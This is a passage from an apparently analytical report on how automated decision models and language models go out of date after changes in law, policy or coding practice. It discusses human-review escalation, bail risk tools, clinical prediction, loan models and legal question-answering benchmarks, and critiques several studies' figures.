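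### Deciding when to send a case to a person

None of these theories specifies how many cases an office should escalate. Wang and Rachev treat that choice as a trade-off between the model's errors and a longer queue.

In the theory, the model gives each arriving case a risk score s, between 0 and 1, that reflects the model's uncertainty. A manager can let the model decide, at an expected error cost of c(s, θ), where θ describes how far the model has drifted. This cost rises with the score and does not fall as drift gets worse. The manager can instead send the case to a reviewer, which costs a fixed fee f and makes everyone behind that case wait longer.

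If q cases are already with the reviewers, let V(q, θ) be the total cost the organisation expects from then on. The best policy is to escalate when

c(s, θ) ≥ f + [V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ)]

The term in square brackets is the cost of adding one more case to the queue, which Wang and Rachev call the shadow price of capacity. Since the error cost rises with the score, the rule sends every case that scores above a threshold to a person.

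Their simulation sets the penalty for an error at 50s² when the model is working normally, and the penalty for a human review at 2. Suppose an extra case in the queue adds a penalty of 6. A person should then take any case where 50s² is at least 8, which means s is at least 0.4. If the queue grows and the penalty for an extra case rises to 16, the threshold for s rises to 0.6, and the model decides some cases that a person would have taken when the queue was shorter.

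Drift doubles the error penalty in the simulation to 100s². If the penalty for the extra case in the queue stays at 6, the threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.28. With the simulation's distribution of scores, the share of cases that go to people would double, from 23% to 46%.

But drift can also raise the price of adding a case to the queue, because the manager expects many more escalations to follow. At a score of 0.4, drift raises the error cost from 8 to 16. If it also raised the price of an extra case from 6 to 14, the threshold would stay at 0.4. Any larger rise in that price would push the threshold up, and fewer cases would reach people even though the model had become worse.

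Wang and Rachev rule this out with their third assumption, which requires drift to raise the error cost by at least as much as it raises the price of capacity. They consider this typical of work such as fraud detection and healthcare, where a missed case costs far more than a delay. As written, the assumption must hold for every score, including zero. In their simulation, a case that scores zero has no error cost with or without drift, so the assumption would hold only if drift never made capacity more expensive. The conclusion can still hold without the full assumption, because the proof needs the comparison only at the old threshold. The simulated threshold did fall under drift. Still, a manager who expects drift to last for months has good reason to expect the queue to be expensive.

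The paper's last theorem adds a safety limit. An organisation decides how much error it will tolerate, which determines the cases that people must review in each state of drift. If the average number of required reviews across good and bad periods is below the reviewers' capacity, some policy is both safe and stable, meaning the queue does not grow forever. If the average is above capacity, no policy is both, and the organisation has to add reviewers or turn cases away.

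### The simulated moderation team

Wang and Rachev simulated 10,000 minutes of content moderation, with ten tasks arriving each minute and five human reviewers. They compared three ways of setting the threshold.

| Threshold | Total cost | Average queue | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Moves with the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Moves with the queue and drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

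About 97% of the saving came from adjusting the threshold to the queue. Adding information about drift cut the cost by only another 3.5%, although it nearly halved the rate of severe errors.

The fixed threshold was a weak baseline. Wang and Rachev say that it produced massive queues, but in their results its average queue was the shortest of the three. Each review takes 50 seconds on average, so an average of 0.22 tasks in the system implies that fewer than 3 in 100 tasks reached a reviewer. The reviewers were idle about 96% of the time while the model made serious mistakes.

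The paper's stated costs suggest that a better fixed threshold was available. A threshold of 0.3 would send reviewers about 4.2 tasks a minute and cost roughly 23 a minute in errors, fees and delay, compared with about 57 for a threshold that sends them as few tasks as the simulated one did. The comparison in the table is therefore better evidence for the value of using reviewers at all than for the value of constant adjustment.

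The paper also makes an arithmetic mistake in giving the reviewers' capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute. Five reviewers who each complete 1.2 tasks a minute can handle only 6.0. The difference could matter because, even without drift, about 6.6 tasks a minute have an expected error cost above the review fee, which is more than the reviewers can handle.

Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers are perfect and never tire, and they suggest fatigue as a subject for later work. Bainbridge's argument gives another reason to doubt the assumption, because reviewers may be out of practice when the extra cases arrive.

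Two other features of the theory fit a policy change badly. The first is the length of the drift, which averages five minutes in the simulation. About 50 tasks arrive in that time, and then the model recovers. After a change in the law, the model stays wrong until somebody updates it or works around it.

The other is the risk score. The benefits model gives a nearly certain prediction for an applicant earning 1,600, so lowering the threshold would send other cases to reviewers long before this one. The paper also proposes triggering the switch with statistical monitors such as the population stability index, which stays the same when only the income limit changes. The manager would have to select claims by income instead.

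### Sixty days in the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office normally sends 50 unclear claims a day to caseworkers, who can decide 80. When the limit rises, the manager also sends them all 150 daily claims from applicants who earn between 1,500 and 1,800, so they receive 200 claims a day.

The backlog follows a simple formula, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for managing the load on human reviewers, states in terms of review time:

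tomorrow's backlog = max(0, today's backlog + new reviews − capacity)

The backlog grows by 120 claims a day and reaches 7,200 after 60 working days, when the corrected model arrives. If caseworkers take claims in order, someone who joins the queue at that point waits 90 working days for a decision.

Reviews then fall back to 50 a day, which leaves room for 30 old claims a day. At that rate, clearing 7,200 old claims takes 240 working days. Including the 60 days when the model was out of date, the office needs 300 working days, more than a year, to get back to normal.

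The clearing time is the lag multiplied by the daily excess during the gap and divided by the spare capacity after it:

60 × (200 − 80) / (80 − 50) = 240

Each extra day of lag therefore adds four days of recovery. More reviewers shorten the recovery because the backlog peaks lower and then clears faster. With capacity for 110 reviews a day, the backlog would peak at 5,400 and clear in 90 days.

The manager could instead stop the queue from growing, as the theory recommends when it gets long. Each day, caseworkers would review the usual 50 claims and 30 of the affected ones, and the old model would refuse the other 120. There would be no backlog, but after 60 days the office would have wrongly refused 7,200 people. Review capacity determines how many people the office fails, and the manager can only choose whether they wait or are wrongly refused. Waiting is probably better if the office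 later pays what it owes, though a late payment will not help someone who has to pay rent this month.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, argues that escalation is ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the period in which an action can still be reversed. It therefore requires the system to deny an action when no one can review it in time. Denial may be a cautious default for an AI agent, but in the benefits office it would repeat the old model's mistake. A provisional payment would avoid this, but the office might have to reclaim money from people who turn out to be ineligible for another reason.

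The manager would not learn any of this from the long-run average in Wang and Rachev's theorem. If such a gap occurs once every 500 working days, the office needs 68 reviews a day on average and has capacity for 80. Under the theorem, the queue is stable because it eventually clears.

Averages can mislead over shorter periods too. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tested fraud-screening systems on three datasets. With no drift, screening on one dataset sent an average of 46% of events to human review. The workload exceeded the limit of a team able to review 50% in 40.8% of the observations, even though the average was below that limit.

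### Adding one rule

Somebody has to write a line of code that picks out incomes between 1,500 and 1,800 to send the affected claims to caseworkers. If income alone decides these claims, a line that grants them is no harder to write, and it would leave caseworkers with their usual 50 reviews a day.

People are still useful while the office writes and tests the new line. If that takes two days, caseworkers can take all 300 affected claims in the meantime. The backlog reaches 240 claims and clears in eight working days, compared with 240 days if human review has to cover the whole gap.

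The added rule cannot decide some claims. Suppose 20 of the 150 affected applicants have irregular earnings that the law does not say how to count. The rule can decide the other 130, and caseworkers can review these 20 along with their usual 50. That makes 70 reviews a day, which is within their capacity.

If there were 30 such applicants, reviews would average exactly 80 a day, which would be too many. In the queueing model that *SARC* uses, the expected wait grows without limit when demand equals capacity, because claims arrive unevenly and a caseworker cannot use idle time one morning to decide claims that arrive the next day.

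An added rule can itself be wrong, and the error could affect up to 130 people a day. The office has 70 reviews to do and room for ten more, so caseworkers could check ten of the rule's decisions at random each day. If the rule gets one claim in ten wrong, they have about a 65% chance of finding an error on the first day and about a 96% chance by the third. They have to check the decisions against the law and the original file, not against the rule's code.

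The hardest change for the office is still the exclusion of people with large savings, because the form does not record savings. A caseworker can phone applicants to ask, but all 750 people a day who earn under 1,800 would need a call, and the office can review only 80 claims.

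## Before-and-after records of models across policy changes

The benefits office is a hypothetical example, and its wrong refusals follow from the assumptions behind it. Records of real models can show whether policy changes do this kind of damage, but they are scarce, and in most of them the effect of a new rule can't be separated from the effects of other changes around the same time.

A complete record would give the old model's accuracy on cases from before the policy change and on cases from after it, along with a newly trained model's accuracy on the later cases. Many reports give only the old model's drop in accuracy. Part of that drop may occur because the later cases are harder to predict, even for a new model. Retraining can recover only the difference in accuracy between the old and new models on the later cases.

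### Donor hearts in the United States

On 18 October 2018, the United States replaced its three urgency levels for heart transplant candidates with six. The new system gave priority to patients who depended on temporary devices or drugs in hospital, and lower priority to stable patients who could live at home with a long-term implanted pump.

*Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* (White, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared high-urgency patients from the four years before the change with similar patients from the four years after it. The study excluded a six-month period around the change and anyone on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. The share of recipients with a balloon pump, a temporary device that helps the heart move blood, rose from 12% to 42%. The median wait for a heart fell from 71 days to 19. Three-year survival after the transplant hardly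 changed, from 86% to 85%.

Some of the rise in balloon pumps probably came from doctors responding to the rule, since a pump now moved a patient up the list. Lucas described this kind of response. White and colleagues also suggest that better equipment had spread and that hospitals had become more willing to put very sick patients on the list.

An older model that had learned to associate balloon pumps with higher risk would have raised its risk estimate for more than three times as large a share of these patients as before, although their survival rate was about the same. White and colleagues did not test any older model, so this is only a reason to look for a problem.

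Liou, Mostofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Survival machine learning methods for mortality prediction after heart transplantation*, tested models that predict the risk of death within a year of the transplant. The main group was 7,160 adults who received a heart between the policy change and June 2021. The comparison group received theirs from November 2014 onwards, and the researchers ended its data in June 2017 so that hospitals' preparations for the new system would not affect it.

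Liou and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on 90% of each group and tested them on the remaining 10%. They scored each model with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model predicted better survival for the patient who lived longer. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The two best models scored 0.628 and 0.627 on the newer patients, but both were trained on data from newer patients. The scores of older models tested on newer patients show how an outdated model would perform, which fitting a separate model to each period does not. The averages below are calculated from the scores Liou and colleagues give for each kind of model.

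| Patients used for training | Patients used for testing | Average C-index | Range over eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Before the change | 0.638 | 0.610–0.656 |
| Before the change | After the change | 0.606 | 0.573–0.633 |
| After the change | After the change | 0.608 | 0.585–0.628 |

Every older model did worse on the newer patients, by 0.010 to 0.061. On those patients, the retrained models did only 0.002 better on average than the older ones, and in four of the eight cases the older model ranked them better than its replacement did. Nearly all of the average drop therefore seems to have come from the newer patients being harder to rank.

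Liou and colleagues conclude that existing models need continual updating. These figures give that conclusion little support, though they do not refute it. The test group of newer patients contained about 716 people, an estimated 50 of whom died within the year. With so few deaths, a C-index near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than most of the differences between the models, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores. One sentence in the paper also presents two of the scores as results for the earlier patients, which conflicts with the paper's table and its statement that every older model did worse on the newer group.

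The models were also weak to begin with. They ranked patients only a little better than chance, so they had learned little that a policy change could disrupt. The C-index measures only ranking, so it cannot show whether the older models predicted too many deaths or too few. Raising every patient's predicted risk by half would leave the score the same.

The other argument for updating is that the useful predictors had changed. One of the best models relied on ECMO before the policy change but not after it, and HIV status also lost importance. But the evidence on ECMO depends on the method. In three other models, which select a limited set of predictors, ECMO was still among the five selected most often for the newer patients. Liou and colleagues warn against reading much into any single predictor.

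The period after October 2018 also included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, so even a large, clear drop in accuracy would have had more than one possible cause.

### Bail reform and "zombie predictions"

The best-known warning about models that stay in use after a policy changes comes from criminal courts. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home, and many courts give the judge a computer-generated risk score. Koepke and Robinson's *Danger Ahead* (2018) reports that legislators in all fifty states had changed their pretrial systems within five years, often making these scores central to the reform.

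Koepke and Robinson warn that a risk assessment tool trained on people released under an old system can keep predicting the old level of risk after a reform, even though the reform may help defendants return to court or stay out of trouble. They call the results "zombie predictions." They exempt tools that their users track and update.

Text message reminders can make a tool trained on earlier cases overestimate how many defendants will miss court. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* cites studies in which reminders cut missed court dates by as much as 25%. Suppose 20 in 100 defendants with a certain score used to miss a date, and reminders reduce that to 15. The tool will still predict 20, which is a third too high. Recalibration can correct this if the reminders help everyone equally, but if they mostly help people who forget their dates and do nothing for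 people who flee, the tool's ranking of defendants is wrong as well.

Journalists have looked for this effect in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county adopted a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in 2015. An order from the chief judge, in effect from September 2017, told judges to impose the least restrictive conditions they could and to avoid money bail where possible. The Appeal analysed the court's figures for October 2017 to December 2018.

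Among released defendants in Cook County, about 1% of those the tool had flagged as a high risk for violence were charged with a new violent crime while awaiting trial, compared with 0.5% of the others. In the data the tool's developers had used, 7% of people with the highest violence score were rearrested for a violent crime. For new crimes of any kind, the rate among people with the highest score was 55% in the developers' data and 24% in Cook County.

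These gaps are in the direction that Koepke and Robinson predicted, but the reform may not have caused them. The developers had drawn on nearly 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions that did not include Cook County, so the comparison is between different places as well as different periods. Results also varied widely among other places that used the tool. In Kentucky, 3% of flagged defendants were rearrested for violence, compared with 14% of those in the highest risk category in New Jersey. Since rates differ this much from place to place, Chicago's rate could have been low without the reform. A better test would compare people with the same score in Cook County before and after September 2017.

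Judges also influenced who appears in the figures. More than half of the high-risk defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended, so nobody can observe what they would have done if released. If judges released the least dangerous of the flagged defendants, the 1% understates the danger of the whole group. Most of those released also had to pay at least $2,000 or accept electronic monitoring, either of which may have changed their behaviour. The outcome measures also differ, because Cook County counted new charges while the developers counted arrests.

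The same detention policy makes zombie predictions hard to correct. If a tool wrongly marks someone as dangerous and the judge jails them, the court never sees the behavior after release that would have shown the mistake.

Judges in Cook County had some information they could use to correct the tool. A court spokesperson told The Appeal that judges received quarterly reports on new offences among the people they had released, and on those people's risk scores. The county could also change what it recommended at each risk level without changing the model, and Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind the tool, said this was the way to account for local conditions. After the order, release rates in the lowest risk category rose above 97%, but most high-risk defendants remained in jail. It is unclear from these figures whether judges were trusting an inflated score or had reasons of their own.

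### Arrest predictions for a younger generation

*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence of overprediction. The researchers used data from a long-running study of children from Chicago neighbourhoods. They trained several kinds of model to predict whether people born between 1979 and 1988 would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s.

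The models overpredicted arrests in the younger group by up to nearly 90%, or nearly 19 predicted arrests for every 10 that happened, according to Harvard University's *How social change brings bias to predictive models*. They overpredicted arrests in every racial group, so comparing error rates between racial groups could have missed much of the problem.

This result avoids two weaknesses of the Cook County figures. The older and younger groups came from the same city, and the researchers followed people from childhood instead of observing only defendants whom a judge had released. But the result shows less about the effect of a particular policy, because the older group grew up with high crime rates and the war on drugs, while the younger group came of age as crime fell and policing changed. Childhood poverty and growing up with a single parent also came to predict arrest differently. New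 laws may have contributed to these changes, but no single date separates the two groups.

Arrests also depend on policing. If officers make fewer arrests for the same behaviour, a model can overpredict arrests even though the behaviour it was meant to predict has not changed. For a judge assessing whether a defendant is dangerous, that would be a different problem from a fall in crime.

The size of the error depends partly on how long the outcome takes to observe. The youngest members of the older group, born in 1988, turned 24 in 2012, the same year that people born in 1995 turned 17. A developer who waited for complete data on the older group and trained a model immediately would therefore have finished just as the younger group reached the age at which the model applied, and the model would already have been wrong for them.

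Sampson, who co-wrote the study, accepts that better maintenance is only part of the answer. *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (Sampson, 2026), an essay for the website Vital City, argues that models also need to account for how the meaning of a risk factor changes from one generation to the next. As a simple first step, Jenkins and colleagues describe including the calendar date among the predictors. A model could then learn that arrests have been falling and project the decline forward. This works only while the trend continues, and a reform that takes effect on a set date is the kind of event that breaks a trend.

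Correcting risk tools can mean raising some predictions as well as lowering others. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) also found that fewer people in younger generations were being arrested, and concluded that risk tools need adjusting. But those who were arrested were offending somewhat more often than before. A tool that predicts whether someone will be arrested at all may now overestimate risk, while one that predicts repeat offences may underestimate it.

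Even just updating their tools would have been an improvement for some courts. According to Harvard University's account, New York City used a tool built in 2003 to predict whether defendants would miss court, and kept using it without an update until 2020.

### Changes in diagnosis codes and hospital records

Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The codes also serve other purposes, such as billing, and a change in coding policy can change the diagnosis recorded for the same illness. The predictions of a model trained to predict the old codes will then disagree with the new records.

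Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, came close to testing this with about 370,000 cases from two German hospitals, a community hospital and a centre for heart disease and diabetes. For each hospital, they trained separate models for sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), delirium and acute kidney injury. They then froze the models and applied them to later patients, up to 2021.

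To establish the correct answers for sepsis and delirium, the researchers used the ICD codes that the hospital assigned at discharge. For kidney injury, they used standard criteria based on laboratory values. A change in coding practice could therefore affect the answers for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury.

The results partly fit that pattern. At the community hospital, the predicted risks for sepsis and delirium no longer matched the observed rates among high-risk patients, but the predictions for kidney injury remained accurate. At the specialist centre, only the sepsis model shifted, and only slightly. Kidney injury was much more common than the other two conditions, so the researchers checked whether the larger number of cases had made the kidney injury model look stable. They reduced the amount of data and then the share of patients with kidney injury, and the model still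 showed no shift.

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues hypothesise that changes in coding policy may explain the mismatch, but they did not identify a specific change or compare records from before and after one. Sepsis and delirium also differ from kidney injury in other ways, including how doctors recognise them. The summary measures of calibration error did not clearly grow over the years, which makes it harder to attribute the mismatch to a change over time.

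The study does include an example of changed practice altering the data. The recorded rate of delirium at the specialist centre rose as the centre worked to improve how its staff recognised the condition. The researchers suspected that earlier records had missed many cases, so they discarded that hospital's data from before 2017. A model trained on those records would have learned to classify many delirious patients as healthy.

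Doctors using the models would probably not have noticed a loss of accuracy. The ranking of patients stayed stable at both hospitals, and an analysis that weighed correct alerts against false alarms found no significant loss of usefulness. But the community hospital's staff would have had more alerts to deal with. The sepsis model raised an alert for 11.9% of patients there in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both years. The number of alerts per case of sepsis therefore rose from about seven to about ten.

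The researchers link the extra alerts to the growing amount of information in each patient's record, which would make the increase a record-keeping effect. But records also grew at the specialist centre, where alert rates stayed level. Neither hospital had the sudden surge in alerts that led a hospital elsewhere to switch off its sepsis model during the pandemic. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus HealthCare, a health software company, and they were evaluating models they had built.

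American hospitals made a much larger coding change on 1 October 2015, when they moved from the ninth edition of the ICD to the tenth. If a model gives weight to an old code for diabetes and the hospital starts sending a new one, the model receives no sign that the patient has diabetes. Staff can prevent this by translating the new codes back into the old ones, or both into a common set of concepts, although not every code has an exact equivalent. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) mentions earlier work that similarly grouped recorded items by clinical concept when a hospital replaced its record-keeping system.

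To measure the effect of the code switch alone, researchers would need to run one frozen model on the same patients coded both ways. Comparing patients from before and after October 2015 would mix the effect of the new codes with that of changes in the patients and their care.

### How fast models decay without a dated change

Guo and colleagues' own experiment shows the difficulty. They studied intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019 in three-year blocks, so the 2015 switch in diagnosis codes falls in the middle of a block. Their models used previous diagnoses along with laboratory results, prescriptions and other records. If the old and new codes did not match exactly, some of the decline in accuracy came from the switch, but the blocks are too long to show how much.

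The results give a sense of how much performance can fall over a decade of ordinary change. Guo and colleagues trained models on patients from 2008–2010 to predict death, a long stay, the need for a ventilator and sepsis. They measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. The largest drop in AUC was 0.090, for sepsis in 2017–2019. Among 100 admissions with 11 cases of sepsis, the old model would miss about one more case than it would have in its early years.

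One more missed case of sepsis per 100 admissions is serious for the patient but hard for the ward to notice. A change in a legal definition can cause a much faster decline, as when the benefits model's accuracy fell by 15 percentage points in a day.

Adding newer data helped only partly. Models trained on 2008–2016 data improved on the oldest models by up to 0.049, but for some predictions they still trailed models trained on 2017–2019 data by as much as 0.071. Most patients in the 2008–2016 data came from years when care was different. The benefits office had the same problem when it retrained on a window full of old decisions.

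Guo and colleagues also tried several methods that look for relationships that hold in every period, since these might also hold in the next. Some of the methods also used unlabelled records from 2017–2019. None reliably beat ordinary training on the same years. This agrees with Nastl and Hardt's finding that models restricted to causal features did not generalize better, though Guo and colleagues tested only changes over time at a single hospital.

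The reason for the decay is clearer for EuroSCORE, the heart surgery score that went about 13 years without a new version. Jenkins and colleagues report that patients' results improved so rapidly that the original score soon became outdated. A fixed score would have increasingly overestimated the risk as surgery became safer. An inflated estimate could discourage a patient from having an operation, and it would make a hospital look better than it was when its death rate was compared with the prediction.

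When survival improves steadily, full retraining may be unnecessary. Jenkins and colleagues describe a method that fits the model to data from all available years, then adjusts the baseline risk using only recent patients. The large sample is kept for estimating how much age or kidney disease matters, while the baseline risk reflects current surgery. This would correct EuroSCORE's main fault, but it would not fix a model in which the importance of a predictor had changed.

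*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* gives figures comparing four ways to manage a loan model, using loans issued each year from 2010 to 2018. The first three are leaving the model alone, recalibrating it every year and retraining it every year. In the fourth, software measures drift in the borrowers' details to determine when to recalibrate or retrain.

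| Updating policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Updates in nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 0.035 | None |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 recalibrations |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 9 retrainings |
| Update when drift triggers it | 0.641 | 0.032 | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations |

As expected, recalibration did not improve the ranking, but it improved calibration nearly 90% as much as annual retraining did. For an error like the overpredicted arrests, where the overall level is far too high, recalibration may be most of what is needed. A single well-timed retraining recovered about 60% of the gain in ranking.

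The single retraining was well timed partly because the researchers could see the whole period. They based the trigger's candidate thresholds on drift in those nine years, then picked a setting that had performed well over the same years. A lender in 2010 would have had to guess which setting to use. The paper also gives inconsistent values for the chosen thresholds in three places. On year-to-year steadiness, the intervals for triggered and annual retraining overlap almost entirely, although the paper presents the triggered policy as the steadiest.

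Annual retraining may have had an advantage partly because the fixed model started with a smaller and less typical sample, in addition to any benefit from fresher data. The fixed model learned from loans issued between June 2007 and December 2009, when the lending platform was new and a financial crisis was under way. Later models had three full years of loans from a platform that was probably much bigger by then. A model trained once on a large, ordinary sample might have performed better in later years.

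The trigger would also be a poor safeguard against a change in the law, because it first checks for drift in the borrowers' details. If it finds little, it does nothing, even when the model's recent error rate is high.

Finally, the experiment uses information a real lender would not have had at the time. The model for 2015 learns from loans issued in 2012–2014, including whether each borrower eventually defaulted. Many of the 2014 loans would still have been running at the start of 2015, so a real lender would have had to use older loans or incomplete results, and would probably have gained less from retraining.

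## Tests of language models on rules that changed after training

Tests of language models can isolate the effect of a new rule, whereas records of transplants and loans mix it with the effects of everything else that changed around the same time. Researchers choose an amendment, write a question whose answer depends on it, and ask the same model that question with and without the new text.

A language model's parameters don't reflect rule changes made after its knowledge cutoff, but its prompt can include documents that do. Suppose the benefits office asks a language model about an applicant who earns 1,600 a month. Without the new regulation in the prompt, the model may apply the old limit of 1,500. With it, the model can give the right answer without retraining.

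### German statutes amended after the cutoff

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, ran the most direct test. They looked through six German statutes, on subjects including tax, building and criminal procedure, for provisions that had changed after 1 November 2024. A language model drafted questions whose answers depended on the changes, and legal experts removed any for which the old and new versions led to the same result, leaving 115. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the Civil Code required a signed letter, but since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough.

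The researchers tested ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data end before the amendments. In some runs the models answered from memory, and in others they could search the web. In two other setups, software read the date in the question, discarded every version of the law not in force on that date, and searched what remained. The table gives the share of answers that earned full marks, with ChatGPT-5.1 first and Claude Sonnet 3.7 second.

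| What the model could use | Right outcome | Right version of the law | Right reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 40% / 24% | 14% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| Web search | 47% / 63% | 17% / 56% | 3% / 17% |
| Date-filtered statutes, searched by meaning | 83% / 87% | 75% / 70% | 50% / 51% |
| Date-filtered statutes, picked from a table of contents | 83% / 83% | 73% / 71% | 46% / 50% |

The 40% figure overstates ChatGPT-5.1's performance. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so random guessing would do about as well or better, and neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any question when answering from memory. A caseworker who read only the conclusions would sometimes see the right answer and have no reason to suspect that the model was using repealed law.

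The models rarely indicated that they lacked the information to answer, although the prompt told them to reply with a set phrase in that case. ChatGPT-5.1 never used the phrase, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 used it 22 times. Prior and colleagues report that in most cases the models confidently applied the superseded provision, but they don't give counts. ChatGPT-5.1 gave an answer without the right version of the law 99 times out of 115, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 87 times, so the counts can be no higher than that. Some of those answers were probably wrong in another way, such as citing the wrong provision altogether.

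Another language model graded the answers. On a sample of 192 answers, its scores agreed closely with a lawyer's. Agreement was lowest on whether an answer cited the right provisions.

Both tested models now have successors that may well have been trained on the rule about the tenant's email, but the successors will have the same trouble with any law the legislature amends after their own training cutoffs.

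### Why a later cutoff may not be enough

A model's training cutoff does not exactly separate what it knows from what it doesn't, so an office cannot tell whether to worry about an amendment just by comparing its date with the cutoff.

In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines that medical societies had revised. Each question offers the current recommendation, a superseded one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". Accuracy fell steadily as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the models' training cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training data, while years of articles repeat the older advice. Guidelines also tend to follow published trials, so a model may have been trained on the evidence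 for a change before any society adopted it, which is less likely with changes to tax thresholds.

GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the superseded one 15% of the time. It chose another wrong answer only 3% of the time, so most of the wrong treatments it picked had once been recommended. It answered "I don't know" to 2.5% of the questions. The older GPT-4o, which answered "I don't know" to 37%, gave the superseded advice about half as often as GPT-5, at 8%.

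Language models can keep applying old law for years after it changes. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law. On ten cases about a 2018 statute and related developments, ChatGPT running GPT-5.2 was right on 70%, Perplexity on 60% and Meta AI on 50%. On two sets of cases about older doctrine, the three scored between 80% and 100%. With ten cases in a set, a couple of answers could account for part of the gap, but the 2018 statute was passed years before any of these systems was trained.

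*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) reports the same pattern in medicine. Twelve models were near-perfect on recommendations that experts had reversed long ago, but on recent reversals GPT-4o scored 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87%. The questions about recent reversals may also have been harder.

Retraining lag may not end with the release of a model that has a later training cutoff. Even if the training data includes the new rule, the old rule may appear in it far more often.

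A model that follows an outdated rule can also support its answer with evidence that was valid under the earlier standard, which makes the error harder for a doctor to spot. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug. The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline recommended considering it, but the 2025 edition dropped it after the withdrawal of the drug's US approval for the cancer the guideline covers.

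### What the wrong version costs on ordinary cases

The researchers chose the changes behind both the German and the clinical questions because those changes altered the answer, but many amendments in ordinary work leave the answer the same.

Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that about half cite law that has since been amended or repealed. On a smaller set of 1,670 cases, they asked 13 open-weight models to decide each dispute and explain why. They gave the models the correct sections of the law, in either the version the court had used or the current version.

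In one social security case, an insured woman died in Thailand leaving no spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed the old-age lump sum. The court rejected the claim in 2014 because the law did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model using the amended text answered that the sister should receive the money, and one using the older text gave the same answer as the court.

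On average, though, models scored only 0.25 points lower out of 10 when they read today's version of an amended section. The whole loss came from 428 cases in which the rule itself had changed, where scores fell by an average of 0.45 points. In the other 331 cases, the legislature had changed only the wording, and scores did not fall. When a section had been repealed outright, the loss was 0.79 points, because today's law contained nothing for the model to cite.

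So roughly four in ten of the amended cases needed no update, which means that a rule change does not always alter the right output. The small average losses can still hide serious errors, because the score follows the marking scheme of the Thai bar examination, which gives credit for reasoning as well as for the verdict. A loss of 0.45 could come from slightly worse answers in every case or from a few reversed verdicts among many unaffected ones. A reversed verdict in the sister's case would change whether she receives the whole lump sum or none of it.

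Akarajaradwong and colleagues also audited 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that grades a model on which version of the law it applied. Such benchmarks can also go out of date. *PoliLegalLM* (2026), a report on a Chinese legal model, notes that some answers in LawBench, a test set built before September 2023, had since become wrong, so a model trained on newer law would be marked down for correct answers. The developers added "as of September 2023" to the questions. Akhtyamov's release test had the same problem because it relied on old answers.

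### How retrieval can still fail

Retrieval is the usual remedy for a training cutoff. Somebody adds the new text to a collection of documents, software searches it for passages related to the question, and the model reads them before answering. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025) makes the standard case for retrieval, that staff can index a new edition of the rules without retraining anything.

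The new text may never reach the model, either because nobody added it or because the search missed it. Web search raised the share of ChatGPT-5.1's German answers that used the right version of the law only from 14% to 17%, even though the law is usually online and nobody should have to add it. The model could choose whether to search, so it may have skipped the search in some cases and found old pages in others. In the Thai study, switching the searchable collection to the right version of the law recovered some of the lost points for models that searched and none for models that didn't.

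Searching a well-kept collection works much better. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, collected 32,436 dated versions of French tax provisions and wrote 209 questions about figures that applied on a particular date. When their software searched the dated collection, it included the right version among the five passages it retrieved for 99% of the questions, and eleven models answered 98.3% correctly on average. The search was easier because 84% of the questions named the article of the tax code, which a member of the public asking about a tax bill would rarely do.

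In the same study, the models answered 3.0% of questions correctly from memory and 2.7% when given only the current version of the correct article. These low scores are easy to misread because Cymbler and colleagues had kept only questions that every model failed from memory, and the current text contained the answer to only one of them. They acknowledge that this selection largely explains both results, so the study's main finding is the 98.3% score.

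#### Old and new versions together

The benefits office needs both versions of the regulation, so it cannot solve the problem by deleting the old one. If someone appeals against a refusal from before the income limit rose, the old limit of 1,500 still governs the claim, but a model given only the new regulation will apply 1,800. Once both versions are in the collection, the software has to tell them apart.

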